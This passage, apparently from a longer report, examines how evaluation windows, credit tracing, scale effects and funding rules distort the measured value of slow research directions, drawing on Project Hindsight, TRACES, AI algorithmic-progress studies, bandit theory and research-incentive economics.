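Two American studies from the 1960s reached very different conclusions about basic research, partly because they looked back over different lengths of time. The first, the US Department of Defense's *Project Hindsight* (1969), examined 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment for technology that earlier equipment of the same kind had lacked. It traced these advances to 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it. About 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science. Only 0.3% were undirected science, which aims to expand knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem.

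The teams counted only work done after the Second World War, so they could look back about 20 years. They found that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a military system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Their window was therefore too short for some of the research they were judging. They also compared each system with its predecessor, so they gave no credit to knowledge that had improved both.

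*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), a study for the US National Science Foundation, had no such cut-off. It traced the histories of five innovations, some back to the 1850s: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites for computer memory, and matrix isolation, a technique for studying unstable molecules. The history of ferrites began with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ended with their first commercial use in the early 1950s. About 70% of the events in these histories were "non-mission" research, done without regard to its application, and this research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

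The TRACES figures give a rough estimate of how much the window matters. About 70% of the non-mission events happened more than 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. A 20-year window would therefore have missed most of the non-mission research and cut its share of all events from about 70% to between 41 and 53%. This is a large distortion, but the share would still be far above Hindsight's 0.3%.

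Other differences between the studies must explain the rest. Hindsight covered military equipment and followed it through development, while TRACES covered civilian innovations and stopped when each one appeared. They also classified research differently, and each sponsor had an interest in the answer. The Defense Department wanted useful weapons technology from its research budget, while the National Science Foundation paid for basic research. Neither study can settle how much basic research is worth, but together they show that the answer can depend strongly on the rules for counting.

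### Gains that appear only at scale

A direction can also look poor because the laboratory tests it on too small a scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied how far improved methods have reduced the computing needed to train language models. They compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM (long short-term memory) design, using small models of at most 29 million parameters.

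The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern Transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets. At 2023 budgets, they estimated that even an early type of Transformer would have a 352-fold advantage. By contrast, most of the smaller improvements they tested, such as better activation functions, gave about the same modest gain at every scale they tried.

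By one estimate, better methods made training 3,360 times as efficient at 2023 budgets, and two changes account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale: the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. The benefit of both depends on the scale of training.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could hurt performance in small tests but improve it in large ones. Suppose a new method is half as efficient as the usual one at 10¹⁶ computing operations, but its relative efficiency doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. It breaks even at 10¹⁷ operations and is 32 times as efficient at 10²². An allocator that screened ideas at 10¹⁶ operations would reject it, no matter how many times it repeated the test at that scale.

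The Transformer is not an example of this, because it was already better in small tests. There may be no good historical example, since a method that everyone rejected early would have left no record of what it could do at scale. The large multipliers are also uncertain, because they come from extending trends in tiny models to budgets many thousands of times larger, and the LSTM might have done better with more careful tuning. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had earlier fitted statistical models to published results and found almost no contribution from methods that change how performance improves with scale. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence is more direct because they trained the competing designs under the same conditions.

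### A gain that did not survive in production

Measurement can also overstate how well a method works. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment with teams of agents, one method scored 0.78 on the research benchmark, far above what human tuning achieved. Wen and colleagues then tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. The method improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

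The method uses the strong model's own preferences to correct the weak teacher's labels, so those preferences need to be fairly clear. On the production data, they were too weak to help much. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw the preferences out because they only asked the model to answer A or B, without letting it reason first. The method may still be useful, but this failure shows that a high benchmark score can depend on features that other data lack. Results varied even among research datasets. The team's best method carried over from chat to both mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding.

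Methods transferred better in the August study. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' winning methods still worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They scored each method on three to five benchmarks, and found that optimising for only one did not produce results that generalised. Moving from a research model to a production system is still a much larger step than a 4.7-fold increase in model size.

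A laboratory is more likely to discover that it has overrated a method than that it has underrated one, because somebody will probably try a method that scores well. Its records will therefore identify many overrated methods but few underrated ones.

### Waiting longer and tracing credit

Extending the evaluation window directly addresses the delay, and tracing results back to their origins addresses the misplaced credit. The table shows what the slow direction's measured value would be under each change. The fast direction's measured value is 0.3 throughout.

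| Share of the payoff visible within the window | Half of it credited to other work | All of it credited correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Tracing alone isn't enough in the example, because the slow direction still measures only 0.2. Waiting alone is enough once more than 60% of the payoff is visible, which takes 4.1 years if the original window is one year and a fifth of the remaining payoff arrives each year. Adding perfect tracing shortens the wait to 1.6 years.

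A longer window also delays the rejection of bad directions. If each direction gets ten experiments a quarter, one that produces nothing would use 40 experiments in a one-year window and about 164 in a 4.1-year window. The allocator can't identify the slow directions in advance, so it may have to give every direction the longer window.

Bandit theory offers little help in choosing the window. Manegueu and colleagues' algorithm adds a second bonus to allow for payoffs that have yet to arrive, but the user has to specify how long delays can be. They prove that, in general, no algorithm can adapt to unknown delays without losing performance. Lancewicki and colleagues consider the harder case where good results take longer to arrive than bad ones, or the reverse. The extra regret then depends on how long it takes for a share 1 − Δ/4 of all results to arrive, where Δ is the smallest gap between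 the best direction and another. With a gap of 0.7, that share is 82.5%, which would take 7.8 years to arrive at the rate above.

Tracing is slow when people do it. Each Hindsight team spent about three months on one system, and many hundreds of people searched old files and their memories to help. AI research agents leave better records. In the August study, agents posted each result with a copy of the code, and described each method and its sources before they knew whether the method worked. An allocator could use such records to find the earlier work that a successful method drew on.

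It would still have to decide how much credit each contribution deserves. Hindsight counted the transistor as one event, like far smaller advances. Tracing back from successes also doesn't measure how much work went into failures. Ten contributions would be an excellent record for a field that ran 20 experiments but a poor one for a field that ran 20,000.

### Tolerating early failure

If people expect to lose their funding after an early failure, they may avoid slow or uncertain directions. Gustavo Manso modelled this in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). A worker chooses in each of two periods between a familiar method with a known chance of success and a new one with an unknown chance. The new method looks worse at first, but a success would make it look better than the familiar one.

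Suppose a researcher has two periods and can use one method in each. The familiar method succeeds 60% of the time. The new method has a 45% chance of always working and otherwise never works. Trying the new method first, and returning to the familiar one if it fails, gives an expected 1.23 successes. Using the familiar method in both periods gives 1.20, so the new method is worth trying.

Suppose a failure in the first period ends the researcher's funding. Trying the new method then gives an expected 0.90 successes, compared with 0.96 for the familiar one. The researcher will choose the familiar method, even though the laboratory would have gained from the experiment. Manso also allows for workers making too little effort, so guaranteeing their pay would not solve the problem. The best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure, and pays well for later success.

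*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) looked for this effect among biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people instead of specific projects, reviews them after five years, and tends to be lenient at the first review. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and require applicants to define their projects in advance. The study compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, and adjusted for differences in the two groups' earlier work.

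The HHMI programme increased the number of papers investigators published by an estimated 39%, and the number among the top 1% most cited by 96%. It also led to more failures, with investigators publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier ones. We would expect this pattern if the funding encouraged them to take more risks. It is harder to explain if HHMI had merely picked scientists who were about to do well.

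The study can't show how much of the effect came from tolerance of failure, because HHMI also gave its investigators more freedom and generous funding. HHMI also didn't choose them at random, so some of the difference may still reflect its skill at spotting talent. Even so, the results are some of the best evidence that longer, more forgiving funding can produce better research.

An AI agent has no career to protect, but a laboratory can create the same incentive to seek quick results by giving more computing time to agents that score well early. Tolerating failure would keep a slow direction going for longer, but it wouldn't correct the final evaluation in the hard case, because the direction would still score 0.1 if the allocator never changed what it counted.

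### Predicting late results from early signs

Instead of waiting, an allocator can try to predict the final payoff from early indicators. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) developed one way to do this in *The Surrogate Index*. They use past cases to learn how a set of early outcomes predicts the long-term one. The prediction for a new case is

S(x) = E[Y | x],

where x is the list of early outcomes and Y is the long-term outcome. They tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, and the estimate was more precise than one based on the full nine years of data, with standard errors 35% smaller.

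The method works only if the early indicators capture every way the programme affects the final outcome, and the link between early and late outcomes is the same in the new case as in past ones. A slow research direction can easily violate both conditions. An allocator that learned from fast directions, whose full value appears within the window, would forecast a total of 0.2 from the slow direction's visible 0.2. It would need past examples of slow directions to learn that an early 0.2 can lead to a final 1.0. Those examples will be scarce if the laboratory has usually cancelled slow directions before their later results appeared.

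Trends can be better indicators than single results. In the earlier example of a method that improves with scale, the method is half as efficient as its rival in a test at 10¹⁶ operations but has caught up by 10¹⁷, which is a good reason to run a third test at 10¹⁸. Gundlach and colleagues recommend checking how gains change with scale for this reason, though each step takes ten times as much compute as the last.

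Such extrapolations can go wrong too. In 2020, OpenAI researchers used experiments on language models to work out how to divide a growing computing budget between larger models and more data. They put too little weight on data, partly because many of their models were small. A DeepMind study corrected the error in 2022, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the corrected rule made training about 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 budgets.

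### Directions that need practice

Some directions start slowly because nobody is good at them yet. Suppose a team's chance of success in direction B after n experiments is

0.6 · (1 − e^(−n/50)).

B's first ten experiments produce about 0.06 useful results each, compared with 0.3 for A, so a ten-experiment test would reject B. B's success rate passes A's after about 35 experiments, and its total output catches up after about 80. The problem is stopping too early, since the allocator could measure B's improvement if it kept going.

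*Explore-Then-Commit with Intelligent Dynamic Expertise Amplification* (Balija and Sahoo, 2026) models research careers as a bandit problem in which expertise grows while a researcher concentrates on one direction. Its 100-step simulations compare two kinds of strategy: those that explore for a fixed period and then commit, and those that keep exploring.

| Strategy | Average total reward |
|---|---|
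| Explore for 10 steps, then commit | 15.47 |
| Explore for 40 steps, then commit | 15.09 |
| Explore for 5 steps, then commit | 13.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 13.93 |
| Optimism bonus | 12.54 |
| Commit at once | 7.41 |

Committing after a short period of exploration did best, but there is little reason to think growing expertise was responsible. When Balija and Sahoo added only the growth of expertise to a basic version of their strategy, reward rose by 3.9%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The results are also hard to reconcile. In that test, the complete system averaged 11.93, less than Thompson sampling had scored in the main comparison. One part of the paper recommends exploring for 10% of the time, and another recommends 15%.

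The model also has the allocator decide where to commit at the end of the exploration period, before anyone has had time to become good at a direction like B. Commitment therefore helps a direction that needs practice only if someone chooses it despite its early results.

### Funding that ignores the measurements

A laboratory can also fund a few directions for several years and ignore their measured results until the period ends. In the hard case, this works where more testing fails, because the slow direction produces 1.0 per experiment whether or not the allocator can detect it. But unproductive directions also keep their funding.

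Suppose several directions each have a measured value of 0.1, but some are really worth 1.0 and the rest only 0.1. Moving an experiment from the fast direction to one of these gains 0.7 if the direction is valuable and loses 0.2 if it isn't. Choosing among them at random is therefore better on average than staying with the fast direction if more than 22% of them are valuable.

The laboratory can't determine that percentage from the measurements, since all these directions look the same. It could estimate the percentage by funding a few directions, chosen at random, until their full benefits appear, and tracing the results carefully. This would take years and give only a rough answer. If 2 of 10 directions proved valuable, the 95% interval for the true share would run from about 3% to 56%, too wide to show whether such funding is worthwhile. To learn much more, the laboratory would probably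 have to pool its records with those of other funders.

### Does faster research shorten the wait?

Automation has already shortened some delays. In the August study, agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, although the researchers who wrote those ideas had no chance to improve them. When research can be scored on a benchmark, a direction that once took months to test fairly might now take days.

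Automation does less to shorten delays outside the experiments. Suppose a direction needs one year of experiments and then four years before its effects show up in products or in other people's work. Making the experiments ten times faster cuts the total from 5 years to 4.1. Large training runs can also be a bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough computing power to use them. In that case, automated research could produce a sudden leap in algorithms, but most of the benefit would have to wait for more hardware. The paper also notes that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected computing budgets to keep growing. If so, automated researchers with less computing power might find methods that pay off on a smaller scale.

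Faster research can make the allocator's problem worse. If a laboratory runs 400 experiments a year and waits four years for each outcome, 1,600 experiments are awaiting results at any time. If it runs 4,000 a year with the same wait, 16,000 are. At that rate, a programme limited to 10,000 experiments would run them all before the first result came back.

The greater danger may be that laboratories will be tempted to shorten the evaluation window. A laboratory that gets most of its results within hours might review its directions every month instead of every year. In the hard case, a fifth of the payoff appears in the first year, and less than 2% would appear in the first month. After the allocator credited half of that to other work, the slow direction's measured payoff would be about 0.01 instead of 0.1, while the fast direction's could still be 0.3.
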